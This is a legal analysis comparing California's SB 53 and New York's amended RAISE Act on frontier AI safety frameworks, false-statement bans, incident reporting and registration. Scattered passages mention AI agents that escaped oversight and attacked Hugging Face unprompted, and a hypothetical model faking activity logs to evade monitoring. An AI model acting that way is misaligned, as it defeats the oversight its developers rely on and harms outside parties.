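Paragraph (e)(1)(A) bars every frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its frontier models or about how it manages that risk. Paragraph (e)(1)(B) also bars large frontier developers from making such statements about how they implement or comply with their frameworks. A smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk from its models therefore breaks the law, but the civil penalty doesn't apply to it.

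Neither part is limited to documents that the law requires. A prohibited statement can appear in a blog post, a sales presentation, testimony to legislators or a confidential summary sent to Cal OES. Exaggerating a danger can also violate the ban. For example, a company would be making a false statement about catastrophic risk if it told investors that its frontier model could design a new pathogen when its own tests had shown that it could not. The ban would not cover a false claim about a competitor's model or about the effect of AI on jobs.

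The law doesn't define "materially" here either, so the test is again whether the error could affect someone's decision. Writing that a safety review took place on Tuesday when it took place on Wednesday would usually be immaterial, but it would be material if the company released the model on Tuesday evening.

Paragraph (e)(2) exempts a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". To meet both conditions, the speaker must have honestly believed the statement and had adequate grounds for believing it. A safety manager who sincerely announces that a model passed every test, without having opened the results, has acted in good faith but not reasonably.

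The law does not specify who must prove that the exception applies. Courts often put the burden of proof on the party relying on an exception, which would make sense here because the company holds the records of who knew what.

### An honest mistake in a system card

In a hypothetical case, a company's framework requires extra safeguards for any model that answers at least 140 of 200 laboratory questions correctly. The company reports a score of 131 in a new model's system card and releases the model without the extra safeguards. A week later, an engineer discovers that the scoring software discarded 12 correct answers, so the true score was 143.

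The published figure was false, and it was material because the true score crossed the threshold. Since the staff believed it, the exception depends on whether they had good reason to. The company would have a strong case if the software had worked properly on five earlier models and a second team had checked the results, but a weak one if the software had displayed a warning about missing answers that nobody read.

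The exception becomes much harder to use once the company knows about the error. Repeating the score of 131 in a new blog post would be a new statement, made without good faith. Leaving the old card online is less clear-cut. The company could argue that it made the statement only once, on release day. The Attorney General could reply that a company continues to make a statement as long as it presents the figure to the public as true. The company could avoid the problem by correcting the card promptly.

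Anthropic has published corrections of this kind, though on less serious points. On 8 April 2026, a day after releasing the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, it removed a quotation that had come from a different model and corrected its account of an outside evaluator's findings. In June, two days after publishing the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it added a credit to CAIS, an outside organisation, for contributing to an evaluation of chemical and biological risk. A large developer must summarise third-party involvement, but the missing credit would hardly have changed anyone's view of the danger.

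### A true statement that leaves out a skipped test

In a harder case, a framework requires tests for biological risk, hacking and evasion of oversight before every release. The equipment for the hacking test breaks down, and the company releases the model without running it. The system card reads, "Following our framework, we tested the model for biological risk and evasion of oversight, and it stayed below our thresholds."

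Each fact in that sentence may be true, since the company did run those two tests under its framework. But an ordinary reader would conclude that the company had done all the testing the framework requires, so the statement is probably misleading. The ban covers "false or misleading" statements, and the word "misleading" would add little if literal truth were always a defence.

The company could answer that the law only required it to summarise the assessments it had done. This argument would be stronger if the card had reported the two results without implying that they were complete. The ban applies to statements, so leaving out the hacking test might not violate it, even though readers familiar with the framework could notice the gap. Good faith would also be hard to establish if whoever wrote the sentence knew that the company had skipped a test.

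The company could have avoided misleading anyone by adding, "We did not run the hacking test because our equipment failed." But it would have been publishing evidence that it had breached its framework, which gave it a reason to write less.

### An executive's claim in an interview

A chief executive tells a journalist, "Outside experts test every one of our models before release." The company makes the same promise in its framework, but three weeks earlier it released a frontier model that no outsider had tested.

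The ban has no exception for spoken remarks, and a chief executive giving an interview normally speaks for the company. The claim is false and specific, and it concerns both risk management and compliance with the framework. "Nobody cares more about safety than we do" would be different, because it is too vague to prove or disprove.

The exception might apply if the head of safety had told the executive that outside testing was complete, and the executive had no reason to doubt it. It would not apply if the executive had personally approved the release without the test. An executive who repeated last year's talking points without checking might have been sincere, but should have done some checking before making a claim about "every" model. A court might still be more forgiving of an unprepared answer than of a system card that lawyers had reviewed for two weeks.

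If the executive believed the claim but the head of safety knew it was false, it is unclear whose good faith counts. The law regulates statements by the developer, so the Attorney General could argue that the company as a whole knew the truth. If only the executive's belief counted, a company could protect itself by keeping its spokespeople badly informed.

California's complaint against OpenAI raises similar issues, although its caption cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, while failing to comply with its own internal policies. It also alleges that in the weeks before the intrusion, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. Under SB 53's exception, it would matter which of the two happened. If staff missed the signs, OpenAI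 could still have made its assurances in good faith, and the dispute would be over whether they were reasonable. If the people responsible for the assurances knew about the signs and ignored them, it would be hard to establish good faith or reasonableness.

### Why a breach and a false claim are separate

Section 22757.15 lists making a prohibited statement separately from failing to comply with a framework, and a company can do either without the other. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 basically asks companies to adopt a safety plan of their choice, communicate honestly about it and change it as needed, "but not violating or lying about it". In the table, the company's framework is assumed to require an outside test before release.

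| What the company did | What it stated | Breach of framework? | Prohibited statement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped the test | "We skipped the test" | Yes | No |
| Skipped the test | "We ran the test", knowing this was false | Yes | Yes |
| Skipped the test | "We ran the test", after a careful check that produced a wrong answer | Yes | No |
| Ran the test | "We also ran a second outside test", knowing this was false | No | Yes, if the claim was material |

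The distinction also applies to the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. A court could find that OpenAI breached its framework but did not make a prohibited statement when it later said it was confident it had complied. OpenAI had already disclosed its reading of the framework in the system card, which is reasonable evidence of good faith.

### Redactions

The redaction rules for frameworks also apply to transparency reports. A company may redact only what is necessary for a permitted purpose, such as protecting trade secrets or public safety. For example, it could withhold biology test questions that would help someone make a weapon. Avoiding embarrassment is not a permitted purpose, so a company could not black out a poor result merely because customers might leave.

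The required description of a redaction can be short. It would probably be enough to write, "We removed two paragraphs on how the model solved a problem in toxin production, because they could help an attacker." A black bar marked "confidential" would not be enough, unless describing the subject would itself cause the harm that the redaction is meant to prevent.

The law doesn't state when the five-year period for keeping the unredacted information begins, but publication is the natural starting point. A developer that published a redacted card on 1 March 2027 would then keep the full text until 1 March 2032. The rule gives the public no right to see the full text, but it preserves evidence that the Attorney General could request in an investigation.

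A redaction can also make the remaining text misleading. If a company ran five tests, redacted the one its model failed and called the results "reassuring", a permitted reason for the redaction would not excuse that description.

The bigger weakness is that a transparency report need only contain summaries. If a developer leaves an awkward detail out of the first draft, that doesn't count as a redaction, so the developer doesn't have to describe or justify the omission.

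### What one system card lets a reader check

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, shows how much an outsider can learn from a detailed report. The two are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is available to the public, while only vetted people and organisations have direct access to Mythos. Anthropic released their successors, version 5.2, in November.

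The card's executive summary touches on all four subjects a large developer must cover. It describes risk assessments and their results, mentions testing by METR, and explains which safeguards Anthropic applied. For four of the summary's claims, the table shows what readers can check and what they have to take on trust.

| Claim | What readers can check | What they must trust |
|---|---|---|
| The model could help people with basic technical training make known weapons, but cannot replace the rare experts needed for new ones | Whether the conclusion follows from the published results | That staff ran and scored the tests properly |
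| METR's findings are consistent with a low risk from automated AI research | Whether METR agrees with this account | That METR had enough access to find a problem |
| Fable 5.1 has the same biological safeguards as Fable 5 | How the public model responds to some requests | That the safeguards really are the same, and have no undiscovered weakness |
| The risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is "low", no longer "very low" | That the rating became worse, and the reason Anthropic gave | That Anthropic has found the incidents that matter |

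The last claim is useful partly because it is unfavourable to Anthropic. The company attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. It also admitted "some uncertainty" about its judgement on weapons. These admissions make the card more credible, but a reader still can't repeat the assessment.

Checking compliance is harder than checking the conclusions. The executive summary refers to the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy and the statutory Frontier Compliance Framework together, so it does not separate the assessments Anthropic is legally required to do from those it has chosen to do. A reader would have to look in the card for each requirement in the Frontier Compliance Framework. Even a complete match would show only that Anthropic had reported each step. It would not prove that staff had finished the tests before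 executives decided to release the model, or that they had reported every unfavourable result.

Outsiders read these documents closely. A review on LessWrong, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, says the card is more than 200 pages long and treats Anthropic's August risk report as "highly relevant" to it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviewed the next card in similar detail and accused Anthropic of "gaslighting" readers about one of the risks from autonomous models. Readers can debate that accusation because the company published its reasoning, but they need evidence from an employee, an outside evaluator or an investigator to settle whether a particular test took place. Ziosi and colleagues therefore argue that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI.

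## How New York rewrote its bill on California's model

The bill that New York's legislature first passed would have required the largest developers to publish a safety document, as California's SB 53 does. But it would also have forbidden them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk, even if they had fully followed the document. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would replace it, and the replacement follows California's text closely. For example, New York's findings list wildfire forecasting among the benefits of AI, as SB 53's do.

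### The safety and security protocol

The original text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (bill S6953-B, 2025), would have required a large developer to implement a written "safety and security protocol" before deploying a frontier model. The protocol had to describe cybersecurity measures and protections that would, if they worked, "appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm". It also had to detail the tests for unreasonable risk and name senior staff responsible for compliance.

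New York's original definition required the protocol's protections and cybersecurity to be "reasonable", a standard the developer does not control. A company can satisfy SB 53 even if the safeguards it describes are weak. Plainly weak safeguards would not have met New York's definition, so the state Attorney General could have challenged the protocol's content.

The developer would have published a redacted copy and sent it to the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division. Either could then have asked for the full version, which the developer could have redacted only where federal law required it. The developer would also have had to record its tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the testing, and keep those records until five years after it stopped deploying the model.

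The bill as introduced included outside audits and protection for whistleblowers, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), but both were gone by the time the legislature voted. Assemblymember Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill with Senator Andrew Gounardes, explained that existing labor law already covered most of the whistleblower section. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists a yearly independent audit among the law's requirements, but neither the bill that passed nor its replacement contains one.

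### Training cost and distilled models

New York's original bill used the same threshold as California, 10^26 operations, but added a cost test. A model was covered only if the computation for its final training run cost more than $100 million at average US cloud prices when training began. A chip that averages 4×10^14 operations per second would need about 69 million hours to perform 10^26 operations. That would cost $139 million at $2 an hour but only $97 million, below the threshold, at $1.40 an hour. Falling prices could therefore have exempted later models trained with just as much computation.

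The bill defined a large developer as one that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computation for training such models. Revenue did not matter, so the bill could have covered a start-up with no sales.

The bill also counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself if its own computation cost more than $5 million. Issie Lapowsky reported in *Transformer*, a publication about AI, that this clause was meant to keep companies such as China's DeepSeek under New York's rules. One of her sources complained that removing it "let China off the hook".

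The text does not quite support that complaint. A company that trained only $6 million distilled models would have needed 17 of them to pass the $100 million mark for a large developer. The clause mattered more for companies already covered. A developer that trained a $300 million model and then spent $8 million on a distilled version would have needed safeguards for both.

### Critical harm and safety incidents

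"Critical harm" meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. It had to result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a human did it. Harm inflicted by another person counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and better design or security could have prevented or reduced the harm.

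The amended law has a lower casualty threshold than the original, more than 50 rather than 100, but the original was broader in other respects. It did not require the casualties to come from a single incident, and it covered any crime involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence. If a hospital's AI model recklessly prescribed fatal doses to 120 patients over several months, and no doctor checked its work, the original might have covered the deaths. The amended definition probably would not, because it requires a single incident and lists only a few crimes.

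The original bill's incident rule was also broader. A developer had to report four kinds of event: a model acting on its own without a user's request, the theft or escape of model weights, a critical failure of controls, and unauthorised use. Each counted only if it provided "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm, but nobody had to be hurt. The deadline was 72 hours after the developer learned of the incident, or learned enough to reasonably believe one had occurred.

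This rule would probably have covered the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, which California officials decided was not reportable under SB 53. OpenAI's agents attacked a real company without anyone asking them to, which is fairly good evidence of increased risk. OpenAI would have had to report it if the models behind them met the computation and cost tests and had some connection with New York.

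The bill would have let the Attorney General seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, as well as an injunction, a court order to stop or correct a violation.

### Lobbying and the governor's rewrite

Both houses passed the bill on 12 June 2025 (Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*), but it did not reach Hochul until December. New York bills go to the governor on request. The bill would have died if Hochul had not acted by the end of the year (Andrews, *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*).

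Opponents used the intervening months to lobby. Lapowsky reported that the American Innovators Network, which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backs, spent more than $300,000 opposing AI regulation in New York that year. Leading the Future, a political fund financed by the same firm and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ran an advertisement against Bores, then a candidate for Congress. Dayen, the executive editor of *The American Prospect*, reported that the investor Ron Conway and the trade group Tech:NYC had recently held fundraisers for Hochul. Bores had also held one, which raised $250,000. Hochul's spokesperson denied that donations affected government decisions, and the payments alone do not show why the governor sided with the industry on most points.

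California enacted SB 53 on 29 September, giving both sides a new argument. That day, Gounardes and Bores (2025), in *California Shows Commonsense AI Safeguards are Possible*, welcomed the law as proof that safeguards on advanced AI were "both necessary and possible", and urged New York to act. AI companies suggested that New York copy California's law, which was lighter than New York's own bill, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025).

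In the second week of December, Hochul sent legislators a draft that replaced the entire bill with SB 53, almost word for word. The legislators took it as a final offer, and a veto looked likely if they refused, according to City & State's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025). On 11 December, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws.

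Hochul then made some concessions. Her draft had allowed 15 days to report an incident and capped every penalty at $1 million. The final deal restored the 72-hour deadline, allowed higher penalties for repeat violations and created a new state office. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) also credits legislators with changing "approaches" to "handles" and adding "in detail" to the framework duty.

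### Why New York signed a text it planned to replace

Hochul could sign or veto the bill the legislature had passed, but she could not rewrite it alone. A chapter amendment gets around this limit. The governor and legislative leaders agree on changes, the governor signs the original bill, and the legislature then passes a second bill that makes the changes. The original was not due to take effect until 90 days after signing, so the legislature had time to replace it before developers had to comply.

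When Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December, she recorded the deal in an approval memorandum, a statement that accompanies the signature. She objected that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She called the agreed changes "clarifications", though they replaced every section of the new article.

In the passage of her memorandum that Davis Wright Tremaine quotes, Hochul wrote that if an unaffiliated third party had modified a model, the developer's incident report could describe the limits of what the developer knew. The final text of the chapter amendment has no such provision, though it does not prevent a developer from including that explanation.

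Bores introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026 as bill A9449, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency* (2026). Gounardes sponsored the Senate version, S8828. The transcript of the New York State Senate's *Regular Session* (2026) shows that senators passed it 58 to 1 on 28 January, without debate, alongside other chapter amendments. The Assembly passed it on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026).

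Read literally, the original text took effect eight days before Hochul signed its replacement. The law firm Alston & Bird gave the original's effective date as 19 March, which is 90 days after 19 December. A developer that released a frontier model on 23 March was therefore, at least on paper, subject to the original's ban on unreasonable risk.

The amendment's timing clauses make this more confusing. One moves the original's effective date to 1 January 2027, and another makes the repeal and the new article take effect on the same date as the original. Someone could argue that the original, having already taken effect in March, stays in force until January. The better reading is that the legislature postponed everything to 1 January 2027, because nobody had agreed to apply the stricter law for nine months and then switch to the lighter one.

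### What changed

The table compares the bill that passed in June 2025 with the amended act.

| Subject | Original text | Amended act | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that spent over $100 million training frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Replaced |
| Main document | Protocol with "reasonable" protections | Framework describing ten subjects | Replaced |
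| Scale of harm | At least 100 casualties or $1 billion | More than 50 casualties or $1 billion, in a single incident | Replaced |
| Events to report | Increased risk could be enough | Actual harm, or deception of the developer that shows increased risk | Replaced |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Replaced |
| Models posing unreasonable risk | Deployment forbidden | No rule | Dropped |
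| Distilled models | Covered above $5 million in computation | Not mentioned | Dropped |
| Repeatable test records | Required | No such duty | Dropped |
| Injunctions | Expressly available | Not mentioned | Dropped |
| Reporting deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours | Kept |
| Review of the document | Yearly | Yearly | Kept |
| Academic research | Exempt | Exempt | Kept |

The amended rule on false statements is stricter than the original in some ways. The original banned false or materially misleading statements only if the developer made them knowingly, and only in or about documents that the law required. The amended act covers statements made anywhere about catastrophic risk, and it excuses an honest statement only if it was also reasonable. Unlike the amended act, however, the original expressly covered misleading omissions.

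The express duty to "comply with" the document is also new and came from California. New York's original bill required a developer only to "implement" its protocol.

### The lost limit on deployment

The most important deletion was section 1421(2), which barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". A companion clause required the developer to put in place appropriate safeguards against that risk. MultiState describes the ban as applying to models that the developer itself judged too risky, but the text had no such condition, so a developer that carelessly missed the danger would still have been bound.

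Suppose a developer's document allows it to release any model that cannot design a new pathogen by itself. Its latest model gives novices real help in making a known pathogen, and the developer releases it with few safeguards. The developer has complied with the amended act's framework duties if it described this policy honestly and in detail. Under the original act, following the document would not have been a defence, because a court would have asked whether the risk was unreasonable.

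The amended act is stricter than the original bill when a developer breaks its own framework without endangering anyone. For example, a developer that promises an outside test for every model but skips it for a plainly harmless one violates the duty to comply with its framework. The original bill's deployment limit would not have applied to that release, because it restricted only dangerous releases. New York replaced that limit with the duty to comply.

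The original limit also applied inside companies, because the bill defined "deploy" to include using a frontier model, except for purposes such as training, developing or evaluating it. A developer that used a dangerous unreleased model to run its finance department could have violated the ban. Under the amended act, internal use does not count as deployment, so only the framework and the confidential summaries of risk assessments address it.

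The limit would have been hard to enforce because the bill did not define "unreasonable". A developer might have tested a model for months without knowing whether a court would accept the remaining risk. This is the best argument for Hochul's complaint about specificity. But courts already decide what is reasonable in negligence cases about new products, and here they could have used the developer's own test records. The complaint explains only part of the rewrite, because the amendment also removed the duty to keep repeatable test records, which was quite specific.

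Lapowsky pointed out that Hochul's draft would not stop a company from releasing a model that failed its safety tests. The enacted text does not either, but a company that promises in its framework to hold back such a model must keep that promise until it changes the framework. City & State reported that, instead of barring such releases, the deal would require developers to include a warning in their safety plans. The final text contains no duty to warn, but it does require a summary of the risk assessments and their results, which the public may not see until the day of release.

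### The dispute over convergence

In a statement that Andrews quotes, Hochul defended the final law as building on California's to create a "unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". Julie Samuels, the president of Tech:NYC, had argued before the signing that matching laws in the two states would amount to a national standard while Congress failed to act. She praised the coordination again in *Tech:NYC Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act*. OpenAI still preferred a federal law, but its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called the combination of the two states "a big step in the right direction". Anthropic was also supportive.

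Because the two laws are now similar, a developer can use the same definitions in both states, and the same framework if it is detailed enough for New York. It does not have to calculate the market price of its training runs for one state and its revenue for the other. The similarity also weakens the complaint in Trump's executive order about "discordant" state standards, though it does not remove the risk of a federal challenge.

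Critics thought New York had given up too much for these benefits. One of Lapowsky's sources complained that SB 53, which was meant as a floor for AI regulation, would "suddenly become the ceiling". Dayen argued that if states weakened their own bills, the industry might not need the federal government to block them. Lapowsky added that a copy of SB 53 would be largely redundant, because the companies already had the same duties in California. The main difference would be that New York's Attorney General could also punish violations.

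New York's law is not entirely redundant, because California's Attorney General might decline to bring a case that New York's would pursue, and New York's duties would survive if California repealed or weakened its own. The concern that the two matching laws will become a ceiling for other states is stronger, because a third state that wants to go further has to explain why it is breaking with both.

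Bores blamed pressure from large technology companies for Hochul's initial rewrite, according to Fox News. After the signing, he and Gounardes defended the law. Bores told City & State that they had moved it beyond SB 53 and shown that SB 53 was "merely a first step". Gounardes called New York's law the strongest in the country. Their statement, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025), lists what New York added, including the new office and the shorter reporting deadline.

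The sponsors' reply is fair as a comparison with California, but it is not an answer to critics who compare the final law with the bill the legislature had passed, which was stronger on the most important point. The sponsors' better defence is that a veto would have left New York with no law, so they had little choice.

The case for a single standard does not fully explain why New York had to drop the deployment limit. New York could have adopted California's definitions, framework and transparency reports and kept the limit as one extra rule, and companies would still have needed only one framework. The industry could answer that developers rarely withhold a model from one state, so New York's limit would in practice have governed releases across the country, including in California, where Newsom had vetoed a similar rule in SB 1047. That is a serious objection to letting one state decide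 which models are too dangerous to release, but it concerns the limit itself and would apply even if the two states required identical frameworks and reports.

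## Where the New York text still differs

California's SB 53 requires a framework that describes how a large frontier developer "approaches" ten subjects. New York's section 1421, in the New York State Senate's text, requires one that "describes in detail how the large frontier developer handles" the same ten. The rest of the framework duty is almost identical. The larger differences come from a new state office in New York that can make rules and that large developers must register with. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law-firm alert, notes that the two laws now share some key definitions but calls other parts of New York's "a marked departure".

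### Whether one document could pass in California and fail in New York

An "approach" can be a general plan, including one that a company has not yet put into practice. New York's verb, "handle," points more clearly to what staff do. "In detail" also requires the company to explain more. The table applies both standards to sentences that a developer might write.

| Sentence in the framework | California | New York |
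|---|---|---|
| "We use outside evaluators where appropriate." | Probably enough | Probably too thin, because it omits who decides, when, and what access evaluators get |
| "Our safety team applies safeguards that it judges adequate in light of the test results." | Probably enough | Probably too thin, because it identifies no safeguards |
| "We are researching how to test for evasion of control." | Doubtful | Almost certainly not enough, because planning a test does not handle the danger |
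| "Before each release, an outside laboratory tests the model for three weeks, and our safety committee reads its report before voting." | Enough | Probably enough |

A framework that covered all ten subjects in sentences like the first two could therefore comply in California and violate New York's law.

California's legislators removed "in specific detail" from their bill, while New York's negotiated "in detail" into a draft copied from California. A court would probably assume that both groups intended these changes to affect the meaning of their laws. This makes it hard to accept that the two standards are the same, though a developer could argue that California already expects a framework to consist of procedures and that "in detail" might only confirm this.

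New York's law does not specify how much detail is enough, so the standard remains uncertain. The law can hardly require developers to publish everything, since it lets them redact material that would help attackers, such as their laboratory questions on nerve agents.

A more detailed framework also gives the developer more commitments to keep. Suppose a developer adds the three-week testing period to its framework to satisfy New York, then gives the laboratory only two weeks. If it uses the same framework in both states, it has broken California's law as well. New York's wording can therefore expand what California's Attorney General can enforce.

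The developer could avoid this by publishing a short framework for California and a long one for New York. Neither law forbids that, though the developer would have to explain why it promises less in one state than in the other. It could not use the short version in New York just because California accepts it, since section 1424 adds New York's duties to those under other laws.

### What New York's office can require

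The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) is part of the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. Section 1429 of the amended act, as the New York State Legislature printed it, authorises the office to adopt rules to implement the act "as needed". No California agency has such a general power over frameworks. Cal OES receives reports, and the Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions.

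Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls the department's authority "broad", which is a fair description of its power over disclosure. DIGIT could clarify what "in detail" means by issuing a template with fields for test scores, specific safeguards and the job title of whoever can stop a release. It could probably also define "extensively" and "substantially modified", which both legislatures left undefined.

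DIGIT can probably make frameworks more informative, but it probably can't decide how safe a model has to be. A rule against releasing any model that gives novices serious help with a nerve agent would go beyond implementing a duty to describe safety practices. New York's legislature also deleted a limit on dangerous releases from the original bill.

A disclosure rule could still change what companies do. If DIGIT required each developer to publish the test score at which a model crosses a danger threshold, the developer could choose the score, but would then have to apply its promised safeguards whenever a model reached it. The developer would be less able to rely on a "holistic judgment", as OpenAI does now.

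Section 1429 also lets the office "consider" additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency, such as providing information after a critical safety incident or sending frameworks to the office. A company might argue that the power to consider requirements doesn't include the power to impose them. This argument seems weak, because the office wouldn't need statutory permission just to consider them.

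Sending DIGIT a document that is already on a company's website could help in two ways. A dated copy would show which version of a framework existed on a particular day, which can be unclear during the 30 days a developer has to publish a change. DIGIT might also ask for the unredacted text, since the right to redact covers documents that a developer "publishes" and does not clearly extend to documents it sends privately.

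Developers could reasonably object to handing over the full text. The act exempts incident reports and reports on internal use from New York's Freedom of Information Law, which gives the public access to government records, but the exemption does not mention frameworks. A developer would have to rely on that law's general exemptions, such as the one for trade secrets.

DIGIT can also put pressure on developers without making a rule. From 1 January 2028, it must send the governor and legislative leaders a yearly report, with any changes to the act it recommends. The report may contain anything DIGIT considers relevant to frontier model safety, subject to limits that protect trade secrets and security. Only the information about incidents has to be anonymous, so DIGIT could tell legislators that a particular company's framework was too vague to be useful.

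Governor Kathy Hochul has suggested going further, saying the state could investigate safeguards such as an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, September 2026). Under section 1429, DIGIT could probably require a company to disclose whether it can shut down its models. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would also have required this disclosure. Making companies build a switch would probably take new legislation.

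### Whether registration amounts to a license

Section 1428 bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York, even in part, unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. California has no similar requirement.

The statement identifies the company, its New York offices, three contacts and its major owners. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5% or more, or has owned that much in the previous five years. A publicly traded company lists only owners of 50% or more.

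The developer must renew the statement every two years, or earlier if a frontier model changes owner or the information changes materially. A start-up that often raises money might have to file again each time a new investor's stake passes 5%.

Like car registration, this requirement identifies the developer and raises money. Section 1428 does not let DIGIT refuse a complete statement, or revoke one because a model is dangerous, so a company with a reckless framework can register as easily as one with a careful framework. The requirement still resembles a license in some ways, because the developer must file before it may operate, its filing expires, and it pays for the system that regulates it.

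The best argument for calling it a license is that the statement must contain "all the information required by the office". DIGIT might use this to demand a company's framework or latest risk assessments. If the company left them out, DIGIT could argue that the company had no valid statement on file and so could not lawfully operate in the state. Even then, DIGIT would be objecting to missing information, and a company that answered honestly would have completed the form even if its answers were alarming.

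The prohibition is also weaker than it sounds, because the act provides for a daily fine if a company fails to file but does not expressly let DIGIT order the company to stop running its models.

The lack of a grace period could cause trouble for companies that grow quickly. A frontier developer whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2027 becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2028. If it files its statement on 10 January, it will have operated unlawfully for nine days, perhaps before its accountants have confirmed the previous year's revenue. It could avoid this by filing early, if DIGIT accepts early statements.

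The payment is a "pro rata" share of the cost of administering the act, but section 1428 does not specify what the share is proportional to. Suppose running the office costs $7 million a year and five developers register, with combined revenue of $700 billion. The smallest, with revenue of $1 billion, would pay $1.4 million if the five split the cost equally, but $10,000 if they paid in proportion to revenue. DIGIT will have to choose a method, and the choice matters far more to a small developer than to a large one.

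Under an equal split, each developer would also pay more if fewer registered. That gives registered developers a reason to tell DIGIT about rivals that failed to register.

DIGIT must publish a list of the developers that file, according to the codified text from the New York State Senate. The list would give the public an official record of which companies consider themselves covered, which California does not provide. A company that wrongly believed it was below a threshold would be missing from it. It is unclear whether the public will see who owns the listed companies. The act excludes only contact details from publication, which suggests that DIGIT is allowed to include the owners but doesn't have to.

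### Reporting deadlines and internal use

The two states define a critical safety incident the same way, but California allows 15 days to report one and New York allows 72 hours. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has.

Suppose an engineer finds strong evidence at 9 a.m. on 1 March 2027 that a frontier model faked its activity logs to escape monitoring, in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk. The company's investigators confirm this on 12 March. The facts known on 1 March were probably enough for a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, so New York's deadline is 9 a.m. on 4 March. California's deadline is 16 March if the engineer's finding counts as the company's discovery, or 27 March if discovery requires confirmation.

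The 72 hours in New York's rule should run from the reasonable belief or the determination, whichever comes first. The company might argue that the word "or" lets it wait for the investigators and report within 72 hours of their finding. But then a developer could always postpone its determination, and the reference to a reasonable belief would have little effect.

This matters when an investigation takes a long time, as OpenAI's did after the Hugging Face intrusion. In New York, an unfinished investigation would not excuse a delay if the company already had enough facts. But an event outside the four categories would still not be reportable under the shorter deadline.

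A report written in New York's three days will probably contain more mistakes than one written in California's 15. New York therefore requires only the date, a short description, the reason the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. The developer may then file an amended report. In both states, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

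New York also has more control over how often developers submit confidential summaries of risk from internal use. A California developer can replace the quarterly default with another reasonable schedule by telling Cal OES, while in New York DIGIT has to agree. If DIGIT refused a developer's request to report every 18 months, the developer would have to keep reporting every three months.

Like California, New York only requires developers to summarise the assessments of catastrophic risk they have made. Spangler describes the duty as filing quarterly assessments, which makes it sound stronger than it is.

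New York's act is clearer than SB 53 about who may see these summaries. DIGIT can pass them to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the Attorney General.

In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. He argues that some of the most serious risks may appear before a model is released, since companies often run more advanced models internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards. The act refers to "other governmental entities" without limiting them to those in New York, which supports his claim that the state needs no new legislation.

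Shared reports may not stay confidential, however, because the act exempts them from New York's public records law but cannot exempt them from another state's. Before sending a document, DIGIT would need to know how well the receiving state could protect it.

### Territory, exemptions and blame

New York's act applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. That includes almost any model sold nationally, because New Yorkers will use it. The limit matters more for unreleased models. If a company trains a model in Texas and only staff in San Francisco use it, New York's duties on internal use do not apply.

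The answer could change if one researcher logged in from Manhattan, because the model would then arguably be operating partly in New York, even though its computations took place in Texas. If the researcher had also helped to train the model, the company would have developed it partly in New York. A company with a large New York office would struggle to keep any important model outside the act, while one with no staff there could do so easily. According to Narayan, most of the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model.

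New York's law exempts accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models. California's law has no such exemption. A large private university can earn several billion dollars a year from tuition, hospitals and grants, which is enough to meet the revenue test. Without the exemption, it would be a large frontier developer if it trained a model above the computation threshold.

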